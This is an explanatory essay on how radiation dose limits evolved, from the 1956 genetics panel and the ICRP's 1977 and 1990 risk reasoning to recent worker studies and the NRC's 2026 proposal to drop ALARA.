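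The letters show that Muller was more certain in public than the latest evidence allowed, but not that he was wrong, since one unrepeated result could hardly overturn a series of others. In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, Beyea reviewed the literature of the time and concluded that it overwhelmingly favoured a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations. He found that Calabrese had paid too little attention to statistics, and that the results that did not fit the line more often suggested a larger effect at low doses than a smaller one.

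Calabrese also objects to how the panel worked. Transcripts of its meetings contain only a brief exchange about whether a threshold might exist, which the geneticist Bentley Glass started as devil's advocate. Five months after publication, Glass asked for a written defence of the assumption because well-informed biologists kept questioning it. The next chairman decided in 1957 that this would take up too much of the geneticists' time. Whatever the panel's motives, this is the more telling criticism, because even if its members agreed on the strength of good evidence, as they may have, they left outsiders no way to check.

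Calabrese also accuses the panel of leaving out three estimates to make its experts appear to agree. The panel published estimates by six of its geneticists of how many mutations would pass to the next generation if every American received 10 R, and their best estimates clustered around five million. Calabrese found that nine geneticists had sent in estimates, and that another three had declined because they thought the question too uncertain. Beyea denies that the panel suppressed any calculations. The panel did tell readers that each estimate might be ten times too high or too low, so it claimed little precision, though it may have understated the disagreement.

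The accusations have since widened. UMass Amherst's *New Calabrese Paper Continues Criticism of NAS* reports Calabrese's claim that panel members ignored human data that challenged their conclusions. In October 2025 he and Selby alleged, in *More fraudulent history of cancer risk assessment*, that the panel had based its estimates on falsified data that greatly exaggerated hereditary risks. Critics have also asked the journal *Science* to retract the panel summary it had printed. According to Calabrese's reply in Atomic Insights' *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine’s “final” answer*, the editors cited a consultant's advice that the no-threshold model now rests on many more papers. He answered that he was tracing how the model first gained acceptance, which later papers cannot change.

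Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, in *Response to Calabrese and Selby*, reject the idea that the modern model depends on the panel at all. They argue that it rests mainly on studies of cancer in exposed people, supported by laboratory biology and a preference for caution, and trace its origin to ICRP recommendations of the mid-1960s. This is a good answer to anyone who would discard today's model because of what happened in 1956, but it is less conclusive as an account of where the model came from. The ICRP had little evidence on cancer at low doses in the 1960s, and the geneticists had already made a straight line through zero familiar to the people who set limits.

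### A working assumption, 1966

The ICRP stated the assumption plainly in recommendations it completed in 1965 and published in 1966. It did not know whether cancer had a threshold dose, so it assumed that even the smallest doses carry a proportionally small risk. It also did not know how risk rises with dose, and saw "no practical alternative" to assuming that the relationship is linear and that all doses add up. The commission acknowledged that both assumptions might be wrong, but was satisfied that they were unlikely to underestimate the risk.

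A straight line between dose and risk was practical because doses could simply be added. If a worker receives 2 rem one year and 3 the next, the added risk is the same as from 5 rem at once. On a curve, or with a threshold, the risk from the next rem depends on the worker's earlier doses and on how much the body has repaired. Employers had no way to know all this, and many lacked even complete records of past doses.

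Under the new assumption, the whole-body limit stayed at 5 rem a year for workers and a tenth of that for the public, with higher limits for less sensitive parts such as the skin and hands. But the meaning of the limits changed. As Smith explains, the limits of the late 1950s implied that a worker could be exposed at that level for decades without appreciable bodily injury. From 1966 the limits were meant to prevent acute injuries and hold the risk of cancer and inherited harm to an acceptable level, but the ICRP did not tie the workers' limit to a figure for that risk until 1977.

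## From a safe dose to an acceptable risk, 1977 to the present limits

In January 1977 the ICRP put a figure on the cancer risk from radiation for the first time, and compared it with the risk of dying in an accident at work. Based on this comparison, it kept the workers' limit at 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. By 1990 its risk estimate was about four times as high, and the commission cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year.

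### The comparison with safe industries

The commission estimated the risk organ by organ, mainly from data on atomic bomb survivors and patients who had received high doses. Its figures for the separate organs add up to 125 cancer deaths if 10,000 people each received 1 Sv. It used a rounded figure of 1 death per 100 people per sievert, or 1 in 10,000 per rem.

It then needed a level of risk that workers could reasonably accept. It chose the average death rate in occupations known for high standards of safety, where no more than 1 worker in 10,000 died each year from the hazards of the job. The test was then

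added risk of death per year of work = average dose in rem × 1/10,000

With an average dose below 1 rem a year, the risk is below 1 in 10,000. The average in large groups of radiation workers was about 0.5 rem (5 mSv), which gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. Radiation work therefore met the standard for acceptable risk, and the commission kept the limit.

The ICRP estimated that a fatal accident shortens the victim's life by about 30 years, and a fatal cancer from radiation by about ten, because the cancer appears so late. Other safe industries also had many nonfatal injuries, while radiation work had few. For both reasons, the commission thought that comparing deaths alone made radiation work look more harmful, relative to those industries, than it was. But the comparison also left out hereditary harm, which the commission estimated would have added about 40 per cent to the total.

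By 1977 the limit had been in force for almost 20 years, so the commission was checking an existing number rather than deriving a new one. Roger Clarke, who later chaired the ICRP, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) that the 1977 text contained little discussion of the basis for the limits.

### How much rested on the average

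A worker who received the full 5 rem every year ran a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year, five times the rate the ICRP had used as its standard for a safe industry. The ICRP replied that this standard was an average, and that some workers in safe industries also had more dangerous jobs than others. That answer is fair as long as few radiation workers receive doses near the limit.

The limit could not ensure this. An employer could stay within the rule and still plan the work so that everyone received 5 rem a year. The commission recognised this and said that such exposure would be acceptable only if a careful cost-benefit analysis justified the higher risk.

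In practice, doses followed a log-normal distribution, in which most people receive little and a few receive much more. Suppose the average is 5 mSv and one worker in a thousand exceeds 50. Half the workforce then receives less than about 3.4 mSv, and only about 2 per cent receive more than 20. A limit of 50 mSv (5 rem) directly constrains very few of these workers. Even a limit of 100 mSv would have passed the 1977 test if the average stayed at 5. The comparison was good evidence that radiation work as employers then ran it was fairly safe, but it gave little reason to choose 50 mSv over some other figure.

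### Three principles

The commission did not rely on the limit alone. The 1977 recommendations set out three requirements, which the ICRP now calls justification, optimisation and dose limitation:

- Nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it brings a net benefit.
- All exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. This is ALARA.
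- No individual should receive more than the dose limit.

Justification concerns whether the exposure should happen at all, which was the main objection to shoe-fitting fluoroscopes.

ALARA applies to exposures that have passed that test. The ICRP expressed the net benefit of an activity as

B = V − (P + X + Y)

where V is the gross benefit, P the cost of production, X the cost of protection and Y the cost of the harm from radiation. V and P do not depend on the level of protection, so the best level is the one at which X and Y together are smallest. An employer should keep adding protection until the next reduction in dose would cost more than the harm it prevents.

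Suppose a shield would spare 100 workers 2 mSv each. By the 1977 estimate, it would prevent 0.002 deaths. At a price of $1,000, the shield costs $500,000 per death prevented, and at $100,000 it costs $50 million. Someone has to decide how much is reasonable, and the commission never recommended a figure. When new evidence raises the estimated risk fourfold, the same shield prevents four times as many deaths for the same money, so employers should buy more shielding even if the limit stays where it is.

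This reasoning adds up harm and benefit over everyone, so it can justify treating one person badly. For example, it could justify exposing one experienced worker to 200 mSv to repair a valve in a radioactive area, because a remote-controlled tool would cost far more than the expected harm. A dose limit rules this out even when the overall benefit outweighs the harm. The ICRP did not regard the limit as a line between safety and danger, though. If a worker slightly exceeded it, the commission thought the failure of control usually mattered more than the extra dose.

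By 1990 the commission had become less confident that employers could optimise protection by formula, since the choice involves preferences between different kinds of harm. It also added dose constraints, which cap the dose from a single source at a fraction of the limit, because a person may receive doses from several plants and each plant's managers can optimise only their own. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the commission gave no guidance on how to use the constraints until 2007.

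### Why the estimate rose

In 1977 the ICRP thought it unlikely that it had overlooked any major hazard at the recommended levels, because researchers had followed heavily exposed groups for up to 30 years. That was long enough for leukaemia but too short for solid tumours. A survivor who was ten when the bombs fell was 42 in 1977, and most cancers occur much later in life.

During the 1980s more of the survivors developed solid tumours, which raised the count and changed how scientists projected future cases. In 1977 the commission had used an additive model, in which the number of cancers a dose adds does not depend on the natural cancer rate. The new data fitted a multiplicative model better, in which a dose raises a person's natural cancer rate by some percentage. Because the natural rate climbs steeply with age, so does the number of extra cancers each year. If the natural rate rises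 with the fifth power of age, for example, both are 32 times as high at 80 as at 40. Many survivors were still in middle age, so the multiplicative model predicted far more deaths to come. Clarke regards this change of model as the main reason for the higher estimate.

Physicists also recalculated how much neutron and gamma radiation the two bombs had released, and concluded that the survivors had received smaller doses than previously estimated. The same number of cancers from a smaller dose means a higher risk per unit of dose.

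The ICRP published the new estimates in its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991). The table compares them with the 1977 estimates. Each figure is the number of fatal cancers expected if 10,000 people of all ages each receive 1 Sv.

| Site of cancer | 1977 estimate | 1990 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow (leukaemia) | 20 | 50 |
| Lung | 20 | 85 |
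| Breast, averaged over both sexes | 25 | 20 |
| Bone | 5 | 5 |
| Thyroid | 5 | 8 |
| All other organs | 50 | 332 |
| Total | 125, rounded to 100 | 500 |

Three-quarters of the increase came from organs that had no separate estimate in 1977. The commission knew then that radiation could cause stomach and lower bowel cancer, but it thought the risk was probably low and assumed that no single organ in this group would account for more than 10 of the deaths. In 1990 it estimated 110 deaths from stomach cancer and 85 from colon cancer. The organs it knew most about in 1977 were largely those whose cancers had appeared early or in unusual numbers, and they turned out to be a poor guide to the risk in other organs.

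For workers, who include no children, the 1990 estimate was 400 deaths instead of 500, or 4 in 10,000 per rem.

### The sum redone

The ICRP was slow to change the limits. In a 1987 statement from Como, it acknowledged that the risk of fatal cancer might be about twice its earlier estimate, but argued that ALARA kept doses far below the limits anyway. The argument had some merit, since the average worker received a tenth of the limit. But it did not apply to the few workers who received much more than the average, and calls for a lower limit continued.

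At a risk of 4 in 10,000 per rem, the 5 rem limit no longer passed the 1977 test. An average dose of 0.5 rem carried a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the rate for a safe industry. A worker at the limit ran a risk of 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. To pass, the average dose would have had to fall to 0.25 rem (2.5 mSv). If the average stayed at a tenth of the limit, the limit would have had to fall to 2.5 rem (25 mSv).

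Instead of repeating the test, the commission considered a worker who received the same dose every year from 18 to 65, and asked what risk would be intolerable for that person. It judged that an annual risk of death of 1 in 100 was clearly too high, and that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that people ordinarily accept at work, provided the worker knows of the risk and gets some benefit from it, and the employer has done everything reasonable to reduce it. Over 47 years, 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to 4.7 per cent.

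The commission looked at four annual doses. Multiplying the total dose by 4 per cent per sievert gives roughly the following:

| Dose each year, mSv | Total from 18 to 65, mSv | Lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 470 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 940 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 1,410 | 5.6% |
| 50 | 2,350 | 9.4% |

Of these doses, 20 mSv is the highest that keeps the risk under 4.7 per cent. When the commission added an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm, the figure for 20 mSv came to about 5 per cent. For comparison, about 25 per cent of people die of cancer anyway.

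The result depended on which measure of risk the commission chose. Under the multiplicative model, a worker's yearly risk keeps rising after they stop work and peaks in their late seventies. Workers who had received 20 mSv a year would pass a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year in their early sixties, and those who had received 50 mSv a year would pass it in their mid-fifties. If the commission had required the risk never to exceed 1 in 1,000 in any year of life, 20 mSv would have failed. It gave more weight to the lifetime total and to the yearly average, which was 7 in 10,000. That choice is defensible because a death at 78 takes away fewer years of life than a death at 50, but it depended on values, and further study of the survivors could not have settled it.

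The new risk estimate made 50 mSv too high, so the cut did not require a stricter attitude to risk. Under the 1977 estimate, a worker exposed to 50 mSv a year ran an annual risk of 5 in 10,000, which would have passed the 1990 test comfortably.

The final limit was a compromise. The drafting group proposed a flat 20 mSv a year. Clarke recalls in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's history that the 12 members split six to six, in the only vote he knew of the commission taking. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the flat limit but refused to use a casting vote. The members agreed on an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, so that employers could keep 50 mSv for a single year.

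### Limits for the public and the unborn

For the public, the ICRP had reasoned in 1977 that people tolerate an annual risk of death of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 from things they can do little about, such as accidents on public transport. At the risk estimate of the time, a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponded to 1 mSv a year over a lifetime. But the commission kept the limit at 5 mSv, because it applied the limit to the people likely to be most exposed to a given source and expected the public's average dose to stay below 0.5 mSv. It had also relied on the average dose being below the limit when it justified the limit for workers.

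In 1990 the commission cut the public limit to 1 mSv a year, allowing more in special circumstances if the average over five years stayed at 1 mSv. At that dose the average risk of death is about 3 in 100,000 a year, and the lifetime risk is 0.4 per cent. That annual risk is higher than the range the commission had called acceptable in 1977. Strictly applying the old range with the new risk estimate would have given a limit of about 0.2 mSv a year. But the 1990 limit marked the level above which exposure was unacceptable, and the commission found that level hard to set for people who had not chosen to be exposed. It also considered how much natural background radiation, excluding radon, varies from place to place. People rarely choose where to live based on background radiation, which makes an extra 1 mSv a year easier to defend than the risk figure alone would.

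The commission wanted a pregnant worker's foetus to have about the same protection as a member of the public. In 1990 it recommended that, once a worker had declared her pregnancy, the dose at the surface of her abdomen should be limited to 2 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy. Employers sometimes interpreted this too rigidly, and the commission later advised that working conditions should make it unlikely that the foetus would receive more than about 1 mSv. It warned employers not to use the rule to discriminate against pregnant women.

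### Who adopted the 1990 limits

By 2005, according to the ICRP, nearly all countries had put the 1990 limits into their national legislation. The European Union did not issue a directive based on them until 1996, and Britain did not replace its 1985 regulations until 1999.

The United States kept its 50 mSv limit largely because it had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not want to reopen them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives this reason and mentions no American objection to the new risk estimates. The limit for American workers therefore stayed at 50 mSv even though the ICRP had withdrawn its justification for that figure.

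In May 2009, the American delegation asked other countries what it had cost to adopt the ICRP's 1990 recommendations, because American officials were considering whether to adopt the newer ones of 2007. The agency's radiation protection committee agreed that the question was useful, but preferred to describe which rules had changed and what resources the work had needed, rather than answer directly in money. It commissioned Clarke and Wendy Bines, a former British regulator, to write the history. As a result, there is no simple total to compare with the lives saved. The cost probably fell mostly on a few kinds of work. In the illustrative workforce with an average of 5 mSv, only about 2 per cent of workers received more than 20 mSv in a year, and some of those could have stayed within the five-year average without any change. The employers of that small group may have paid considerably more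 for extra staff, remote tools or longer shutdowns.

### The lens of the eye

The ICRP also had to lower a limit that it had based on a threshold. Radiation can cloud the lens of the eye, and enough clouding is a cataract. The commission treated this as a deterministic effect. In 1977 the ICRP concluded that even 15 Sv, spread over a working life, would not cloud the lens enough to interfere with vision. Dividing by 50 years gave

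15 Sv / 50 years = 0.3 Sv, or 300 mSv, a year

The commission later halved the limit for workers to 150 mSv, and in 1990 it set a limit of 15 mSv for the public. Critics asked why the public needed a limit ten times lower if everyone had the same threshold. The commission answered that children might be at least twice as sensitive and that the public could be exposed for about twice as long. Those two reasons explain a factor of about four, so the rest of the tenfold difference was extra caution.

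In April 2011 the ICRP announced that the threshold was about 0.5 Sv for X-rays and gamma rays, whether the dose came all at once or over many years. This was a thirtieth of the 1977 figure, and the ICRP cut the workers' limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year.

Much of the new evidence came from people exposed decades earlier. Atomic bomb survivors who had received moderate doses were more likely than others to need cataract surgery in old age. Eye examinations of workers who had cleaned up after the 1986 Chernobyl accident found clouding of the lens at doses below 1 Sv, more than ten years after exposure. Doctors who guide instruments through blood vessels under X-rays also had more clouding than people of similar age. Earlier studies had included few people with low doses and had often missed the first small changes in the lens. They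 had also usually stopped too soon, because clouding takes longer to appear after a smaller dose.

The new threshold is uncertain too. Small cloudings do not always grow into cataracts that impair sight, and the evidence is much weaker for slow exposure than for a single dose. The statistical range around some estimates includes zero, so the data do not rule out that there is no threshold, in which case the harm would behave more like cancer.

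Even if the 0.5 Sv threshold is right, the new limit of 20 mSv a year does not keep every worker below it. A worker exposed at that limit would reach 0.5 Sv to the eyes in 25 years, and 0.94 Sv over a 47-year career. At the older limit of 150 mSv a year, the worker would reach 0.5 Sv in little more than three years. The older limits had failed by a far wider margin, although the 1977 commission believed it was dealing with the easier kind of harm.

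### The current review

The ICRP last replaced its general recommendations with *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), which updated the weights for organs and types of radiation but kept the three principles. It is now revising them again. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* describes three phases, in which the commission identifies topics, develops them through specialist task groups, and combines the results in new recommendations. An open workshop early in the process drew about 1,500 participants from 100 countries.

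The commission has largely finished identifying topics for the review, and a record number of task groups are working on dozens of them. Its main aim is to make the system simpler to understand and use, and it expects the revision to take several years. The review remained its central priority in 2025, according to its annual report, ICRP (2026). Part of the discussion returns to the judgement behind the 1990 limit. In February 2026, *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) re-examined when people can regard a radiation risk as tolerable, and what it means to reduce that risk as far as is reasonable.

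## The dispute over doses below the limit, and the US proposal to drop ALARA

Few radiation workers now receive doses near the legal limit, so the dispute is mainly about the much smaller doses that most of them receive. If those doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, as LNT implies, employers have a reason to keep reducing them, and the American limit of 50 mSv a year looks too high. If doses below some threshold do no harm, much of the effort to reduce them is wasted. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its limits and a linear model of risk, but to drop ALARA.

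### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size, one of which has received an extra dose of radiation. According to figures the NRC uses, about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and each extra 10 mSv causes about 5 deaths per 10,000 people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the excess at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researchers need it to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference between the groups. This gives

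people needed in each group = 2.8² × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (extra risk)²

| Extra dose, mSv | Extra deaths per 10,000 | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 5 | 10 million |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 billion |

Detecting harm from a tenth of the dose requires a hundred times as many people, and researchers must follow all of them until they die. Real studies need somewhat fewer people because they compare workers across a wide range of doses, but much of their information then comes from the few workers with high doses.

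A larger study also does not remove bias. If the exposed group smokes slightly more, and this raises its baseline cancer death rate from 20 to 20.2 per cent, the increase looks exactly like the effect of 40 mSv.

Cancers caused by radiation are easier to detect when the cancer is otherwise rare, because there are fewer ordinary cases to confuse them with. MDedge's *Study confirms small blood cancer risk from CT scans* describes research on nearly 900,000 people who had scans before the age of 22. For every 10,000 children who received an average of 8 mGy, the researchers expected one or two radiation-related blood cancers over the next 12 years. (A milligray, or mGy, measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays and gamma rays it is about the same as a millisievert.) Part of the excess could be due to children who were scanned because they were already ill. Even so, this is some of the most direct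 evidence of harm from doses around 10 mSv.

### Nuclear workers in three countries

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines dose records and death registers from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 workers for an average of about 35 years. Of these, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers matched on country, sex, age, social position and other factors, and ignored doses from the last ten years because tumours take time to develop.

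The study found that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77. Workers who had received 100 mGy therefore had a death rate about 5 per cent higher than unexposed workers. The average dose was about 21 mGy, which implies an increase of about 1 per cent, or perhaps 300 of the 28,089 deaths.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for workers with lower total doses:

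| Range of total dose, mGy | Increase in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27 to 77 |
| 0–200 | 97% | 55 to 139 |
| 0–100 | 112% | 45 to 180 |
| 0–50 | 138% | 20 to 260 |
| 0–20 | 130% | −133 to 406 |

A threshold at 100 mGy would fit these results badly, because the risk already rises with dose below that level. The data provide almost no information about doses under 20 mGy. The interval for 0 to 50 mGy excludes zero, but an interval at the more common 95 per cent level would probably just include zero. The estimates also suggest that each unit of dose does more harm at low doses than at high ones, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

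INWORKS has no individual smoking histories. To test whether smoking had biased the estimate, the researchers left out lung cancer, which reduced the estimate only slightly, to 46 per cent per gray. They also found no clear link between radiation and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to. Both results make it unlikely that smoking explains most of the excess.

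A harder problem is that the risk was 20 per cent per gray for workers hired before 1958 and 122 per cent for those hired later. The British epidemiologist Richard Wakeford called the results "disappointingly difficult" to interpret for this reason. In their reply, *Worker studies and their interpretation*, Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason to expect the same risk in groups that differ in age, birth year and habits. They doubt that poor early dose records explain the gap, because such records should also have distorted the leukaemia results, which hardly varied with the date of hire. They think it more likely that radiation adds proportionally less to the risk of people who already have a high cancer rate, such as the heavy-smoking older generations. This is plausible, but they cannot test it directly without smoking histories. The overall figure of 52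 per cent is an average of two very different ones, and until someone tests this explanation, it is unclear which applies to a worker hired today.

A 2026 review, *The impact of long-term low-dose ionizing radiation on human health*, also cites an INWORKS estimate that deaths from urinary cancers increase by 186 per cent per gray. Estimates for single types of cancer vary more by chance because they are based on far fewer deaths, so this one should be given little weight until other studies replicate it.

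### Comparison with the survivors

Official risk estimates still rest mainly on the atomic bomb survivors, although they received their dose in an instant. Among men aged 20 to 60 when the bombs fell, deaths from solid cancer rose by 32 per cent per sievert, with an interval of 1 to 50 per cent. The INWORKS estimate is higher, but the two are statistically compatible. Among survivors followed until 2003, the lowest dose range in which researchers could detect a significant effect was roughly 0 to 150 mGy.

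Experts have often assumed that a slow exposure does less harm than a sudden one of the same size, and the ICRP's 1990 estimates included a reduction for this. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that slow exposure was less harmful in nuclear workers. Workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, had a risk per gray three to four times lower than those in INWORKS, which could support the older assumption. But many Mayak workers also took in plutonium, and their early doses are very uncertain.

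### A million Americans

The Million Person Study, which the NCRP coordinates, aims to follow a million American workers and veterans in about 30 groups. *The U.S. Million Person Study of Low-Dose-Rate Health Effects* (Daur 2025) describes it as nearly 12 times larger than the survivor study. Most subjects received less than 300 mGy. They include nuclear plant workers, submariners, soldiers who witnessed weapons tests, and 3,300 radium dial painters. The researchers use medical insurance claims to find out who smoked, which may help them separate the effects of smoking from those of radiation. INWORKS could do this only indirectly.

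Mixed results for about 600,000 people point to a risk of leukaemia, a very low risk of lung cancer, a possible link with Parkinson's disease and inconsistent increases in solid cancers. Daur estimates that the final combined analysis is three to five years away with proper funding, and 10 to 15 years away at the 2025 funding level.

Industrial radiographers, who use gamma rays to inspect welds and castings, are one of the largest groups. *Mortality among U.S. Industrial Radiographers Exposed to Ionizing Radiation, 1969-2019* (2026) covers 123,401 of them, with an average dose to the colon of 18 mGy. Each 100 mGy raised deaths from most kinds of leukaemia by 45 per cent (95 per cent interval 5 to 85 per cent). It raised deaths from solid cancers by 6 per cent, almost the same as in INWORKS.

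However, most of that 6 per cent seems to have come from lung cancer. Without lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the increase was 2 per cent, with an interval of −3 to 7. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease also rose with dose, which suggests that the more exposed radiographers smoked more. Many of the radiographers had worked in shipyards, and the group had six times the expected number of deaths from mesothelioma.

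The interval includes both zero, which supporters of a threshold can point to, and the INWORKS estimate of about 4 per cent per 100 mGy for solid cancers other than those of the lung and its lining. Even 123,401 people were too few to distinguish between the two.

### The case for a threshold

Critics of LNT argue that cells respond actively to radiation. *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities*, a 2024 review, objects that researchers often treat a rise in DNA breaks after a small dose as evidence of harm. Cells also break and rejoin their own DNA when they switch genes on, so more breaks need not mean more danger. The review makes a similar point about reactive oxygen molecules, which radiation produces but cells also use as signals. On this view, a small dose may have no effect, or may even stimulate defences against other damage (hormesis).

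The NRC accepts that cells respond to radiation in complex and probably adaptive ways. But a threshold would require either that repair be perfect at low doses or that a single track of radiation through a cell be unable to cause lasting damage. Ordinary cancers show that defences against tumours sometimes fail without any extra radiation, and NRC staff saw no reason why they should work better against tumours that radiation starts. This argument is based on biology rather than measurement, so it makes a threshold less likely but doesn't rule one out.

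Advocates of hormesis also cite places with high natural radiation and low cancer rates. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis*, a 2018 review, acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. Such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. Residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, had fewer cancer deaths than the national average, but when researchers later divided them by the radon level in their homes, they found no difference between the groups.

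Even if a threshold exists, it may be too low to matter for the workers' limit. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. A worker exposed at the American limit would pass that level in less than three months.

The argument from cost does not depend on a threshold. If the risk from a small dose is tiny, an employer can spend more on avoiding it than the benefit is worth, and the money could save more lives elsewhere. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says that "people just drove doses as low as possible" and lost sight of what was reasonable. This objection is compatible with LNT, and the ICRP addressed it in 1977 through its cost-benefit test for ALARA.

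### The case for keeping the straight line

Regulators have to assume something about the risk of small doses, so defenders of LNT do not need to prove that every small dose causes cancer. The ICRP wrote in 2007 that studies of people gave the model "considerable, although not decisive" support, and that below about 100 mGy such studies could not settle the matter alone. INWORKS has since found increases in cancer deaths in that range, where the ICRP had little evidence.

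In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT. Among other changes, the petitioners asked the agency to double the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year and give the public the same limit, partly because small doses might be beneficial, an idea known as hormesis. The agency refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. In April 2026 an article in *Science* returned to the dispute and called for more data and broader expert review, according to ORISE, an Energy Department institute that contributes to the Million Person Study.

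### Too high, too low or about right

By a rough calculation, 100 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 100 if it raises the rate of solid cancer deaths by 5 per cent, as INWORKS suggests, and 20 per cent of people die of these cancers anyway. For the same dose, the NRC's figure implies 1 in 200 and the ICRP's 1990 estimate for workers implies 1 in 250. On the INWORKS estimate, a career at the international limit of 20 mSv a year would carry more than twice the risk that the ICRP accepted. At the lower end of the INWORKS confidence interval, the risk is close to the official figures. The radiographers' 2 per cent, which leaves out lung cancer, also matches the ICRP's estimate fairly well.

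None of this supports the American limit of 50 mSv. For that dose to pass the ICRP's 1990 test, the true risk would have to be about half the ICRP's estimate. The radiographers' results are consistent with a risk that low, but the central estimates of the larger studies are at or above the ICRP's. The 50 mSv limit is probably too high by the ICRP's standard, and 20 mSv may be too.

No such study could detect an effect at the public limit of 1 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that a person who received 1 mSv every year for 70 years would have a 20.35 per cent risk of dying of cancer instead of 20 per cent. Whether the added risk is acceptable depends on what the person gets in return and who decides.

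### The order and the proposal

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to reform the NRC, aiming to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order called LNT flawed and directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. It also directed the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which nobody would have to take further precautions.

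The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules for its laboratories and weapons sites, has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The NRC announced its own proposal to drop ALARA on 1 July 2026. It published the text on 15 July and gave the public until 31 August to comment (Greenberg Traurig, *NRC proposes removing ALARA from radiation protection rules*, 2026). The rule was still a proposal on 27 August (Brumfiel, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). The commission had said in July that it expected to finish within months.

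The White House may have wanted the NRC to go further on the science. The NRC found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use, and it rejected purely determinate limits because no scientific consensus supports a threshold dose for cancer. It also kept the annual limits for workers and the public.

It proposed instead to delete ALARA and require a "graded approach to dose management", in which precautions increase as doses approach the limit. The proposal and the guidance planned to accompany it give these steps:

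| Expected dose in a year | What the employer or operator does |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Trains the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Monitors the worker's dose |
| Worker, above 50 mSv | Uses a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Public, below 0.25 mSv | No analysis of further reductions |
| Public, 0.25 to 1 mSv | Compares the cost of a reduction with its benefit |

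The rules already contain the steps for workers. The proposal gives no further example with a fixed dose between 5 and 50 mSv, the range where ALARA now has most of its effect. The NRC intends to suggest in later guidance measures such as shielding and extra planning.

That guidance would let employers judge a measure by its cost per person-rem, meaning 1 rem (10 mSv) avoided by one person or a tenth of that by each of ten people. The NRC's standard value is $5,200 in 2014 dollars. At its own risk estimate, this amounts to

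$5,200 / 0.0005 deaths per rem = $10.4 million per death prevented

At $5,200 per person-rem, a shield that spares 100 workers 2 mSv each avoids 20 person-rem and would be worth up to $104,000. The test is not especially lax, but many companies now spend well above that rate, so those that adopted the test would have grounds to spend less.

### Limits with more room in them

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The proposal does keep the basic annual limits, but it makes them easier to exceed.

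Under a new procedure, an employer could let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv. Someone who had received 5 mSv in each of the last four years could receive 100 mSv in the fifth. The ICRP allows 100 mSv over the whole five years. American rules already permit a special exposure of this kind, but no employer has reported using it since 1991. The NRC attributes this to paperwork and the rule's restriction to exceptional circumstances. The new procedure would be easier to use, but the most a worker could lawfully receive over a long career would still average 50 mSv a year.

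The proposal would let plants apply for public dose limits above 1 mSv in particular cases, and would remove the present ceiling of 5 mSv on such requests. The NRC would also raise its benchmark for doses from radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. It estimates that 70 years at the current level would add 3.5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and 70 years at the new level would add 8.7 in 10,000. The Environmental Protection Agency would have to decide whether the new level still leaves the "ample margin of safety" that the Clean Air Act requires.

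### Reasons and objections

The NRC mainly objects that nobody can say when a dose is as low as reasonably achievable. An employer who fears an inspector's disagreement will take every available measure, including poor ones, and inspectors may judge similar plants differently. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says industry has long made the same complaint. The commission considered simply clarifying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but decided that this would not settle the matter for long.

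This argument has some merit, since the ICRP never said how much money was reasonable either. But the NRC could have added its $5,200 test to the existing rule, which would have made "reasonable" far less vague while keeping the duty to reduce doses. Under the proposal, the test is only one acceptable method, and it would appear in guidance issued after the rule.

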